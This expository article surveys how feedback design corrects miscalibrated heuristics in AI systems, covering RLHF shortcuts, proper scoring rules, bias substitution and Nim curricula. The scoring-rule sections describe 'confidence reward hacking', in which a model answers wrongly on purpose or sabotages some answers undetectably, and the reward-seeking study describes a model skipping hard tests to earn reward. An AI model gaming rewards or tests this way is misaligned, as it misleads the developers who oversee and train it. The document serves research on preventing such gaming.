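# Correcting Miscalibrated Heuristics in AI Systems Through Designed Feedback

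## What a learned heuristic is and how feedback shapes it

A learned heuristic is a simple rule that a trained AI system relies on because the rule worked on its training data, whether or not anyone intended it. Image classifiers, robots and language models all acquire such rules, and many are useful. A heuristic is miscalibrated when it gives a cue more or less weight than the cue's reliability warrants. For example, a system that scores written answers may favour long ones even when the extra length adds nothing. Developers shape modern systems largely through feedback, so changing the feedback is an obvious way to try to correct a heuristic. They can change what earns a reward, who judges the system's output and when, which cases they include, and what tests they run before training continues. Evidence on whether such changes work comes from mathematics, machine-learning experiments, products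 in use and the psychology of human learning.

### How a model acquires rules that nobody wrote

A language model learns how to answer questions from examples, rather than following rules written by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI, explains that a neural network, made of layers of connected nodes, takes in examples, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections, when it makes mistakes. These adjustments determine which patterns the network detects.

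Training runs in stages. In pretraining, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples. A language model, for instance, learns to guess the next word of a text. Any regularity that improves the guess tends to survive, including one that holds only in the kind of text the developers happened to collect. In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, developers train the model further on a chosen dataset, such as radiological images or, for a chat assistant, examples of good replies.

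The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and a reward makes similar outputs more or less likely in future. Researchers call the model in this setting the policy, meaning the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the reward can come directly from that program. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

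Most writing has no such checker, and there developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, set out the standard form. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r such that the probability of a person choosing response A over response B is

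σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, two options with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and a wide gap in scores puts that probability near one or zero. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise its average score, minus a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

RLHF therefore involves two learners, and either can learn a heuristic. The reward model learns cues from the human judgements, and the policy learns whatever raises the score the reward model gives it. Ye and colleagues name verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) among the cues that reward models have learned this way.

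### Heuristics and shortcuts

A heuristic is not in itself a fault. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four language models complete sums such as 226 − 68. They found neither a general procedure for subtraction nor a memorised table of answers. In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, about 200 nodes in each of the middle and later layers did most of the computation, and many of them responded to fairly crude patterns. One became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the score of the numbers in that range. Many such small increases together gave 158 the highest score. The researchers could sort 91% of the most important nodes into recognisable rules, and they called the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They traced it on sums the model had got right, so rules that do not individually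 amount to arithmetic can together produce correct answers.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes something similar in the company's model Claude, which adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the approximate sum and one for the exact last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the one. People explain addition that way, but it doesn't match the computation Anthropic found inside the model, so asking a model which rules it follows is a poor way to find out.

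A shortcut is a heuristic based on a cue that correlates with the right answer in training but does not determine it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned position. At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three work on pictures with the original layout, so testing on more of those pictures would not show which rule the network had learned.

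The same problem occurs with larger and messier datasets. Geirhos and colleagues cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. The token was a good predictor at the hospitals that supplied the training scans but useless elsewhere. A cue's reliability depends on the setting, so a rule that is well calibrated in one setting can be badly miscalibrated in another.

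### Two meanings of "miscalibrated"

The word covers two faults, one in the weight that a system gives to cues and one in the confidence that it states.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured the misplaced weight that models judging written answers give to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to turn answers to 100 questions into pairs that differed mainly in the amount of that feature. They then compared the judging models' choices with the majority vote of three people. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. People tended to slightly prefer answers with less of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model clearly tended to prefer answers with more of it (+0.36).

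The right weight for a cue is seldom zero, though. The judging models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred lists too. As a result, the reward models' choices differed from people's in only about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any feature in the study. The study uses human preference as its standard, and people may not always prefer the better answer.

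A model's stated confidence can be miscalibrated whatever cues it used to reach its answers. If it says it is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers, about ninety should be right. If only sixty are, its stated confidence is too high.

Anthropic found that Claude by default declines to answer questions for lack of information, and that an internal signal for familiar names switches this default off. This usually works well, because a model that recognizes a name often has other information about the person. Sometimes it has none, but the signal may still switch the default off, and Claude then produces a plausible invention.

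A system can also be well calibrated while relying on the wrong cue. The pneumonia classifier could have reported probabilities that matched its success rate perfectly at its training hospitals, because knowing the hospital did help predict the disease there. Accurate confidence on familiar data is therefore weak evidence about which cue a system is using.

### The red box and the blue box

A model can learn the wrong rule even when all the feedback it receives is correct. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, illustrate this with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. An annotator compares pairs of attempts and always chooses the one with the large box. In every pair, the large box is red and the small one is blue. The annotator chooses by size, but colour fits every judgement equally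 well, so a reward model can reach zero training error using colour alone. If it is later given a large blue box and a small red one, it may favour the red one.

A reward model with two weights illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a box earns *a* points for being large and *b* points for being red. In every training pair, the annotator prefers a large red box to one that is neither large nor red. The Bradley–Terry formula gives that choice a probability of σ(*a* + *b*), so the judgements constrain only the sum of the weights. The model scores by size alone if *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, and by colour alone if *a* = 0 and *b* = 3, but both versions give each judgement a probability of 0.95. A thousand more pairs of the same kind would add the same amount to each version's training error, so they would not favour either one.

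The annotator then compares a large blue box with a small red one and prefers the large blue box. The probability of that choice, σ(*a* − *b*), is 0.95 under the size rule and 0.05 under the colour rule. This one judgement therefore helps distinguish the two rules, which a thousand judgements without such a pair could not do.

This does not drive the weight on colour to zero, but a model with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 still picks the large box in every possible pair, which is enough for this task. A prudent designer would collect more than the single odd pair, because if the annotator mislabels it, the model learns the opposite lesson. A large network, unlike the two-weight model, might also memorise a single odd pair as an exception.

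Hwang and colleagues also tested simulated robots with cubes of two sizes and two colours. With camera images as input, an ordinary reward model for the picking task ranked 83.3% of new pairs correctly when the larger cube was red, as in training, but only 16.7% after the researchers swapped the colours. A score that far below half means that the model mostly favoured the small red cube, as a colour rule would. When the model instead received the cubes' size, colour and position as numbers, accuracy after the swap fell to 54.0% in the picking task but stayed at 98.7% in a pushing task. One-sided feedback therefore makes it possible for a model to learn the colour rule, but whether it does depends on other things, such as the task and the form of the input.

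More data helped only somewhat. When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, a reward model trained on preferences alone improved from 57.3% to 69.3% on the colour-swapped picking task. Part of the gain may have come from the model learning two tasks at once, with the larger cube red in one and blue in the other, which made its data less one-sided than in the box example. Hwang and colleagues propose having annotators add a reason to each preference.

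### What a designer of feedback can change

The pair with the large blue box changes which cases the feedback covers. A designer can also change the feedback's content, accuracy and timing, the order of the tasks, and the checks between rounds of training. Together, these make up the feedback regime.

The content of feedback is what the judge reports. A bare preference between two attempts carries at most one bit of information. A judge could instead mark each step of a solution, or score the model's stated confidence against the truth.

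Accuracy is whether the reports are right. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that noise in the stated preferences, irrelevant features in the data, and gaps in what the system observes can each make wrongly learned rewards worse. Policies trained against such rewards moved into situations unlike those the reward model had learned from, where they earned high predicted reward but low true reward. Accuracy alone does not solve the problem, since the annotator in the box example never errs.

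The timing of feedback matters because some answers look good at first and turn out badly later. Someone who judges an answer immediately can reward only how good it looks. Waiting lets them reward how it turned out, but the system then gets less feedback, and gets it later.

A well-known example of the effect of coverage comes from the video game CoinRun, where a coin normally lies at the right-hand end of each level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to run right and generally ignored coins placed elsewhere. This fault became rarer as the researchers placed the coin randomly more often during training. Partial coverage can also help. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The psychologist Robin Hogarth made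 a similar distinction for people between "kind" environments, where feedback matches the situations in which they will use the lesson, and "wicked" ones, where it does not.

A designer can also improve coverage by choosing comparisons well. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) gave some of their simulated agents a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops, so a reward model can treat still water as a sign of reaching the goal. Their algorithm selects the comparisons it estimates will be most informative for the reward model. It beat the alternatives on average in five of six tasks, but with five runs per task, they call the statistical evidence not particularly strong.

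The curriculum is the order and proportion of training tasks. It could matter because a rule that works on early tasks may persist into later ones where it no longer does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers typically alternate between further training and tests until the model meets their specifications. These checks between rounds are also feedback, because developers use the results to decide what to change next.

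### Three questions for any study of a correction

Suppose a developer changes the feedback and the system's behaviour improves. How much this shows depends on whether the researchers identified the faulty rule, whether the feedback changed it, and whether the test ruled out other explanations.

Several rules can produce the same errors, so a list of errors does not show which rule produced them. Geirhos and colleagues identified the rules they studied by moving the shapes, Bharadwaj and colleagues by varying one feature at a time, and Nikankin and colleagues by tracing individual nodes.

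Researchers need a comparison to tell whether the feedback caused an improvement. If a developer adds pairs with large blue boxes and also doubles the length of training, an improvement could come from either change. Training a second copy of the model for just as long on the old kind of pair would show whether the new pairs made a difference. In RLHF, researchers also need to compare the policies, since repairing the reward model does not guarantee a repaired policy.

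Even a careful comparison can leave other explanations open. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They considered training a model on invented documents in which the grader favours one style of code. If the model then uses that style more, it may be following the grader, but it may also have inferred that users want the style, or the documents may just have made the style salient. So they trained two copies of the model on different documents. In one set, the grader favours the style and another authority, such as the user, prefers its opposite. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. They then measured the difference between the copies. Because both copies read about both styles, the effect of salience should largely cancel out.

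Correcting a behavior requires knowing whether it comes from a learned heuristic or from reasoning about the grader. For example, a model may mark difficult software tests to be skipped out of a narrow heuristic, without considering the grader, or because it has worked out that skipping earns reward. Penalizing skipped tests could stop the skipping in both cases. But Højmark and colleagues warn that in the second case, the training may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward.

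## Mathematical results on what feedback can and cannot teach

Some limits on feedback hold however much data a developer collects, and researchers can prove them without training a model. Other proofs show how to design a reward that a model cannot increase by misstating its confidence or by answering wrongly on purpose. The most recent proofs concern corrections to a reward, and address when a developer can use a test to distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved elsewhere.

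### What comparisons leave undecided

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier proofs that comparisons identify a reward only up to such a shift, which may differ between prompts.

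The shift makes no difference to the trained policy. Let the penalty for leaving the starting model, here called the reference policy, be β times the policy's divergence from it. For a reward R, the best possible policy is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. For every β points by which one answer outscores another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. Five extra points for every answer multiply all the weights equally, and the common factor cancels because the probabilities must sum to one.

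Gaps in coverage do more damage. If the options in every pair differ by the same amount on two cues, the data alone cannot show which cue people cared about, just as the red and blue boxes could not separate size from colour.

Cues in written answers, such as length and detail, are usually correlated, but not perfectly. Enough comparisons could therefore separate their effects in principle, but very many might be needed. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.95 between two cues makes the variance of each estimated weight about ten times what it would be if the cues were uncorrelated.

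Two reward models can also rank every pair of answers identically and still train different policies. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and β is 1. If the better answer scores one point higher, the best policy picks it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95% of the time. How often people choose each answer carries information about the size of this gap, but a test that counts only correct rankings ignores it.

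The constant that cancels in training can also distort later attempts to correct the reward. Suppose a reward model gives two extra points to every answer to a hard prompt, and hard prompts also get longer answers. In a regression across all prompts, longer answers would be associated with higher scores, even if length had no effect on the score among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting a length term would then penalize long answers even though the policy had no incentive to write them. Lamparth and colleagues avoid this by measuring each answer's score and features relative to the average for its prompt.

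### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

For tasks with checkable answers, the usual reward scheme gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an admission of ignorance. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p, whatever confidence the model states. Guessing therefore never has a lower expected reward than admitting ignorance.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model's guesses with those of a student in an exam. They asked an open language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so if wrong answers and blanks both score zero, guessing has a higher expected score than not answering. They argue that a few extra tests for made-up answers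 will not change much while the main benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete, reward guessing.

The same paper proves that a model will face questions of this kind even if its training text contains no errors. A pretrained model produces invalid statements at least roughly twice as often as it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid if used as a classifier. The bound is close to exactly twice when wrong statements far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities fit the training text well. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later feedback has to teach the model how to respond to questions whose answers it has not learned.

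### A reward for honest confidence

A designer can ask the model to state a confidence q with its answer, and score both. A scoring rule sets a penalty based on the stated confidence and the outcome. It is proper if the average penalty is lowest when q equals p, the true chance that the answer is right. One proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between q and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

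Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the reward for correctness. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so honest confidence gives the highest average score for any given answer. That score is p², which grows with p, so among honestly rated answers, the one most likely to be right scores highest. An answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average if the model reports 30% confidence, and −0.27 if it reports 90%. If the model has another answer with a 60% chance of being right, giving that answer and reporting 60% scores 0.36 on average.

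The two parts of the reward could have conflicted, because a model can make its confidence perfectly accurate by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the Brier version, this earns exactly 0, less than the average reward for an honest attempt with some chance of success.

### When the reward favours a wrong answer

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also proper. It charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty grows without limit as a model becomes confident of the wrong outcome. Put in place of the Brier score, it gives an honest 30% answer an expected reward of

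0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31.

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns about 0, which is more.

Damani and colleagues derive the general condition. Let S(p, 1) be the penalty for a right answer at confidence p, S(p, 0) the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the bonus for being right. As the chance of being right increases, the expected reward for an honest answer changes at the rate

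λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

A better answer can earn less than a worse one if the expected reward for reporting confidence honestly ever falls as p, the probability of being correct, rises. To prevent this under the Brier score, the bonus for a correct answer must be at least 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Under log loss, it must be at least ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough. With log loss and a bonus of 1, the honest reward falls until p reaches about 0.27, then rises.

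Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, find that a model's expected reward returns to zero only at p ≈ 0.648, where p is the probability that its best answer is right. Below that threshold, the model would gain by answering wrongly on purpose, which they call confidence reward hacking.

A model could also sabotage only some of its answers. Suppose it has a 30% chance of being right when it tries, but it tries only one time in three and writes gibberish otherwise. It is then right 10% of the time. If it states 10% confidence, its expected reward under the log scheme is about −0.23, compared with −0.31 if it always tried and stated 30%. Because its stated confidence matches its accuracy, a calibration test would not detect the sabotage.

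### Conditions that rule this out

Tan and colleagues consider any scheme that gives f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where both functions are smooth. They ask that f never fall and g never rise as q grows, that q = p always be a best choice, and that the expected reward for honest answers never fall as p rises. They prove that a scheme meets all these demands over the whole range from 0 to 1 exactly when:

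1. f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q for every q, where the prime marks the rate of change;
2. this common ratio, h(q), is never positive;
3. f is at least as large as g as q approaches 0.

If h is negative everywhere, q = p is the only best choice and a better answer always earns more.

The proof starts from the expected reward, p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q). For this to peak at q = p, its slope must be zero there, so p·f′(p) + (1 − p)·g′(p) = 0, which rearranges into condition 1. Given condition 1, the slope at any other q is (q − p)·h(q). If h is negative, the reward rises until q reaches p, then falls.

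Condition 3 ensures that an honest model cannot expect to earn more by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right. The honest reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f never decreases with p and g never increases, it is enough to check this at the lowest confidence.

Damani and colleagues' reward passes, with h = −2 and with f and g both starting from 0. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks condition 3, because a right answer with confidence near zero then earns about −1, while a wrong one earns about 0. The model would earn more by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right was below one half. Plain right-or-wrong grading, with h = 0, passes only the weaker test because it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly but also none to report its confidence honestly.

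A designer can still use logarithms by shrinking the log penalty and limiting the confidences a model may state. With a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, this scheme is safe for confidences above 1/203. A designer can also give q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which satisfies all three conditions over the full range.

Schemes that all favour honesty can penalise mistakes differently. When the true chance is 80%, the Brier version gives the same penalty, 0.01, for claiming 90% or 70%. The second logarithmic scheme penalises the overclaim by about 0.039 and the underclaim by about 0.019. A perfect learner would make neither mistake, but the difference could matter for a model that is still some way from the optimum after training.

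### Setting a threshold for answering

Kalai and colleagues' proposal is to let the model abstain, and to set the penalty for errors so that it should. As Tan and colleagues state the rule, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the designer chooses. Answering has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and at t = 0 the rule turns back into ordinary grading.

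A single threshold teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold. At t = 0.75, the best choice is to answer whether the answer is 76% or 99% likely to be right. Tan and colleagues show that combining many thresholds recovers a full scale of confidence. Suppose stating a confidence q commits the model to answering under every threshold below q and abstaining under every threshold above it. Adding up the results with a positive weight on each threshold gives a scheme that meets Tan and colleagues' strict conditions, provided the total is finite. For example, the weight 2(1 − t) gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is Damani and colleagues' reward. Conversely, every scheme that passes the weaker test is a weighted sum of threshold rules, apart from fixed amounts added to f and g.

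In all these derivations, p is the chance that the grader accepts the answer. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers. A model that is right half the time scores best by reporting 55% confidence. The proofs also assume that each answer is wholly right or wholly wrong, which fits arithmetic problems better than essays.

A reward also cannot give a model knowledge of its own limits. Suppose half the questions have a 90% chance of success and half a 10% chance, and the model cannot tell them apart. Its best option is to give 50% confidence every time, which is well calibrated but of little use, and gives an average reward of 0.25 under the Brier version. Telling them apart would raise the average to 0.41, so the reward favours learning the difference, but the model can learn it only if something in the questions reveals it.

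### How removing one bias can strengthen another

When a task has no checkable answer, developers often try to correct a learned reward one cue at a time. Lamparth and colleagues study the effect of lowering a reward's dependence on a single cue, such as length, and then training a policy on the modified reward. They call the cue spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other listed cues are fixed.

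Their standard correction uses a regression to find the weighted sum of cues that best approximates the reward model's scores on an audit distribution, the fixed set of examples used to check the reward. They then subtract the unwanted cue's term from the reward. On those examples, the new reward has no linear dependence on that cue, and its linear dependence on every other cue is exactly the same as before. A check of the unwanted cue on the audit examples will therefore always succeed.

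The policy, however, produces its own answers, and the cues may be correlated differently in those answers. Lamparth and colleagues call the distribution of these answers the policy-induced distribution. They compare the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the corrected reward, and classify the result by how the true reward changes and whether the average of any other spurious cue shifts.

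| Change in true reward | No other spurious cue shifts | Another spurious cue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-operation | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Overcorrection can happen in two ways. The correction may subtract too much, in which case a smaller one would work, or it may discard real information that the cue carries about quality. Length is a likely example of such a cue, since a longer answer may also be more complete. The outcome can also depend on the audit examples, because a different set gives different regression weights. The same correction method might succeed when applied to human judgements but fail when applied to a language model's.

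This example uses Lamparth and colleagues' formulas to show how substitution happens, but its figures are illustrative and do not come from their paper. Each answer is represented by two numbers, its length and its confidence, both measured relative to the reference policy's average. The reference policy draws them from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in which each has variance 1. Their covariance is −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. The faulty reward gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence, and β is 1.

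With a linear reward, the best policy keeps the variances and covariance and changes only the averages. Each cue's average moves by its variance times its weight in the reward, plus the covariance times the other cue's weight, all divided by β. Under the original reward, average length and average confidence therefore both rise by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the designer removes the reward for length, average length becomes −0.5 and average confidence becomes 1.0.

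The bias towards confidence has doubled after the correction, although the reward for confidence is unchanged. The reward for length had been offsetting part of this bias, because making answers longer also made them less confident. The corrected reward is no stronger overall, since the variance of the scores under the reference policy is 1 both before and after the correction.

If the covariance were +0.5, the same correction would reduce the average for confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. The table's right-hand column would still apply, because the definition includes any shift in another spurious cue, even a beneficial one. Anyone using these classes should therefore report the direction and size of the shift.

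### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test confined to the audit examples can solve this problem. They construct four cases that have the same audit distribution, original reward, corrected reward, true reward, list of cues and β, but different reference policies. Any score calculated from the cues and rewards on the audit examples, even the true reward, is therefore the same in all four cases, but the outcomes are successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection.

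The two-cue example extends to four such cases, again as illustrative arithmetic. Quality is a third number, with variance 1. The true reward equals quality, and the faulty reward also gives one point for it. Quality does not vary with confidence, but it may vary with length in the reference policy's answers. The designer removes the reward for length.

| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in average confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
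|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The covariances describe the answers of four different reference policies. An audit set collected elsewhere contains no trace of them.

The theorem covers common ways of scoring a reward model, including ranking accuracy and correlation with the true reward, as well as benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench. It does not cover tests of a trained policy's own answers, such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies. Those tests give some indication of true reward, but they do not show whether another spurious cue has shifted.

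One could object, with some reason, that the proof gets its result by varying something the audit was never meant to measure. If the audit examples come from the reference policy, the formula for the best policy gives their new weights after training, so a tester could in principle calculate the new averages without training anything. Lamparth and colleagues limit their claim to audits whose examples come from another source, which they describe as standard for reward-model benchmarks.

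Reweighting would also be hard in practice. The length-penalty experiment used β = 0.02, so one extra point of reward would multiply an answer's weight by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Almost all the weight would fall on answers too rare to appear in any sample.

Tests that use only rankings also cannot detect changes in the overall spread of the scores, even with a single reference policy. Removing a cue can change this spread. Doubling every score, for example, leaves the rankings the same but moves the best policy further from its starting point, just as halving β would. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the size of the scores before and after a correction.

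### What measuring the policy's own answers can establish

A second, positive theorem shows that a tester can determine the outcome class by measuring the cues and the true reward on the answers of both optimised policies, before and after the correction. The proof is short because the classes are defined by these same quantities. The sign of the change in true reward separates success from failure, and the shifts in the other cues separate clean outcomes from substitution.

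Its assumptions are demanding. Rewards and cues must be bounded, no cue may duplicate a combination of the others, and the tester must be able to vary each cue while holding the rest fixed. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the last condition is fragile, because a very short answer has little room for exclamation marks and their number therefore cannot vary independently of length. The tester also needs the true reward, or a good stand-in for it, and a complete list of the spurious cues, since a cue missing from the list can absorb the bias unnoticed.

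The theorem also applies only to averages. If a correction made half the answers far too confident and the other half far too hesitant, average confidence might not change, and the test would then detect no substitution.

For practical use, Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a policy briefly on the corrected reward, or generating several answers per prompt and keeping the one that scores highest. Testers should then measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers, and repeat the test with a second reference policy from a different model family. With finite samples, they should count a shift only if it exceeds a margin that allows for noise.

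### What the proofs assume about training

The formula for the best policy describes training at its exact optimum, for a single prompt followed by a single answer. It assumes that the probability of each answer can change separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so an adjustment that favours one answer also alters others. A run of a few hundred steps at β = 0.02 is unlikely to come close to the optimum. The formula also does not apply when training omits the penalty for leaving the reference policy, as Damani and colleagues did.

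The scoring proofs show which behaviour earns the most reward, but a model may never find it during training. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the gameable log reward reduced accuracy to almost nothing on one mathematics dataset but left most of it intact on another. Training cannot reinforce giving deliberately wrong answers with low confidence if the model never tries it. Under a sound reward, a model may also stop at moderately accurate confidence because small changes bring little improvement.

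The theorem on measuring policies is the least exposed to this problem, because comparing the average length, confidence and accuracy of two existing policies doesn't require either to be optimal. The result describes only those two training runs, because a longer run, a different β or another starting model could put the same correction in a different class.

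## Experiments where the correct rule is known

Only experiments can show whether training produces the behaviour that a reward favours. Their results are easiest to interpret when the experimenters already know the correct rule, such as the winning strategy of a simple game. The experimenters can then list likely shortcuts, work out which mistakes each would cause, and compare these with the trained system's mistakes. After changing the feedback, they can check whether the system now follows the correct rule or has learned another shortcut.

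In *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics*, Villani, Daniels and colleagues apply this design to Nim, posed as a reasoning task in ordinary language. Players take turns removing counters from piles, and in the usual version whoever takes the last counter wins. Because the researchers know the best strategy and the simpler rules that approximate it, they can see when a model's performance levels off at one of those rules during training. They can also implant a particular heuristic, or steer the model around it, by changing the curriculum.

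### A rule that works only on even piles

A one-pile version of the game, given here as an illustration, shows how such a heuristic can go unnoticed. On each turn, a player may take one, two or three counters. The winning move always leaves a multiple of four, because the player can then answer whatever the opponent takes so that the two moves together remove four counters.

Suppose a player knows only that it should leave an even number, and chooses at random among the moves that do so. With a pile of 10, its only such move is to take two, which is correct and leaves 8. The same is true of every even pile it can win. With a pile of 7, it can take one and leave 6 or take three and leave 4, but only taking three is correct. It therefore finds the winning move only half the time on odd piles of three or more.

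Feedback on even piles cannot reveal this fault, however many piles the player sees. It also cannot distinguish this player from one that always takes two. The table compares four rules on piles of three or more, grouped by the remainder when the pile is divided by four. It omits multiples of four, where no move wins.

| Rule | Remainder 1 | Remainder 2 | Remainder 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
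| Leave a multiple of four | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leave any even number | 50% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Take one from odd piles, two from even | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Always take two | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33% |

Two of the faulty rules have the same average, so an overall accuracy score would not tell them apart. The breakdown by remainder does.

Playing whole games would also reveal that something was wrong, because the opponent can turn an even pile into an odd one. Suppose a player that leaves any even number starts from 10, against an opponent that never misses a win and otherwise moves at random. That player wins five games in nine, while a player using the full rule wins every game. But a lost game does not show which move was the mistake.

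### Identifying a heuristic from a plateau

Villani and colleagues describe the simpler rules in Nim as coarser versions of the full strategy that treat several remainders as the same. A player that distinguishes only odd from even sorts the four possible remainders into two classes of two. If players could take up to five counters, the remainder after dividing by six would matter, and a learner could sort the six remainders into two classes of three or three classes of two.

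Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found partial solutions of this kind in networks that predict the combined result of a sequence of operations. Some Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, identified the right class of results but spread their predictions almost evenly among its members. Their accuracy was close to one divided by the size of the class, so accuracy that levels off at one half suggests classes of two.

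Accuracy alone could still mislead, as the Nim table shows, so Zhang and Li also intervened inside the networks. In some cases, they took the part of the internal state that seemed to carry the class in one run and put it into another run. The class moved with it, which is good evidence that the network was using that part of the state.

The partitions also depended on the type of network. In standard Transformers, every partition that Zhang and Li recovered consisted of the cosets of a normal subgroup. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, passed through these and other partitions during training, even with the same number of parameters. A curriculum designed to avoid plateaus in one type of network may therefore not suit another.

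### Which curricula help

In the one-pile game, a curriculum that starts with even piles rewards the even-number rule as highly as the full rule. Including odd piles from the start rewards the full rule more. Arithmetic cannot show whether a learner that began with even piles would abandon the even-number rule when odd piles appeared. Villani and colleagues' result suggests that the choice of early tasks can matter, but also that training can pause at a heuristic and later move past it. A stricter test would be to implant the heuristic, train on balanced piles for some time, and measure how much of it remained.

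Most curricula order tasks by difficulty instead. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives conditions under which this exponentially reduces the number of attempts needed to learn. A model that learns from rewards must produce a good answer before the reward can reinforce it, and if a problem has many stages, good answers may be extremely rare at first. If there are 20 stages and each halves the chance of a good answer, learning the whole problem directly takes on the order of 2^20 attempts, or about a million, while learning one stage at a time takes about 20 × 2 = 40, ignoring constants.

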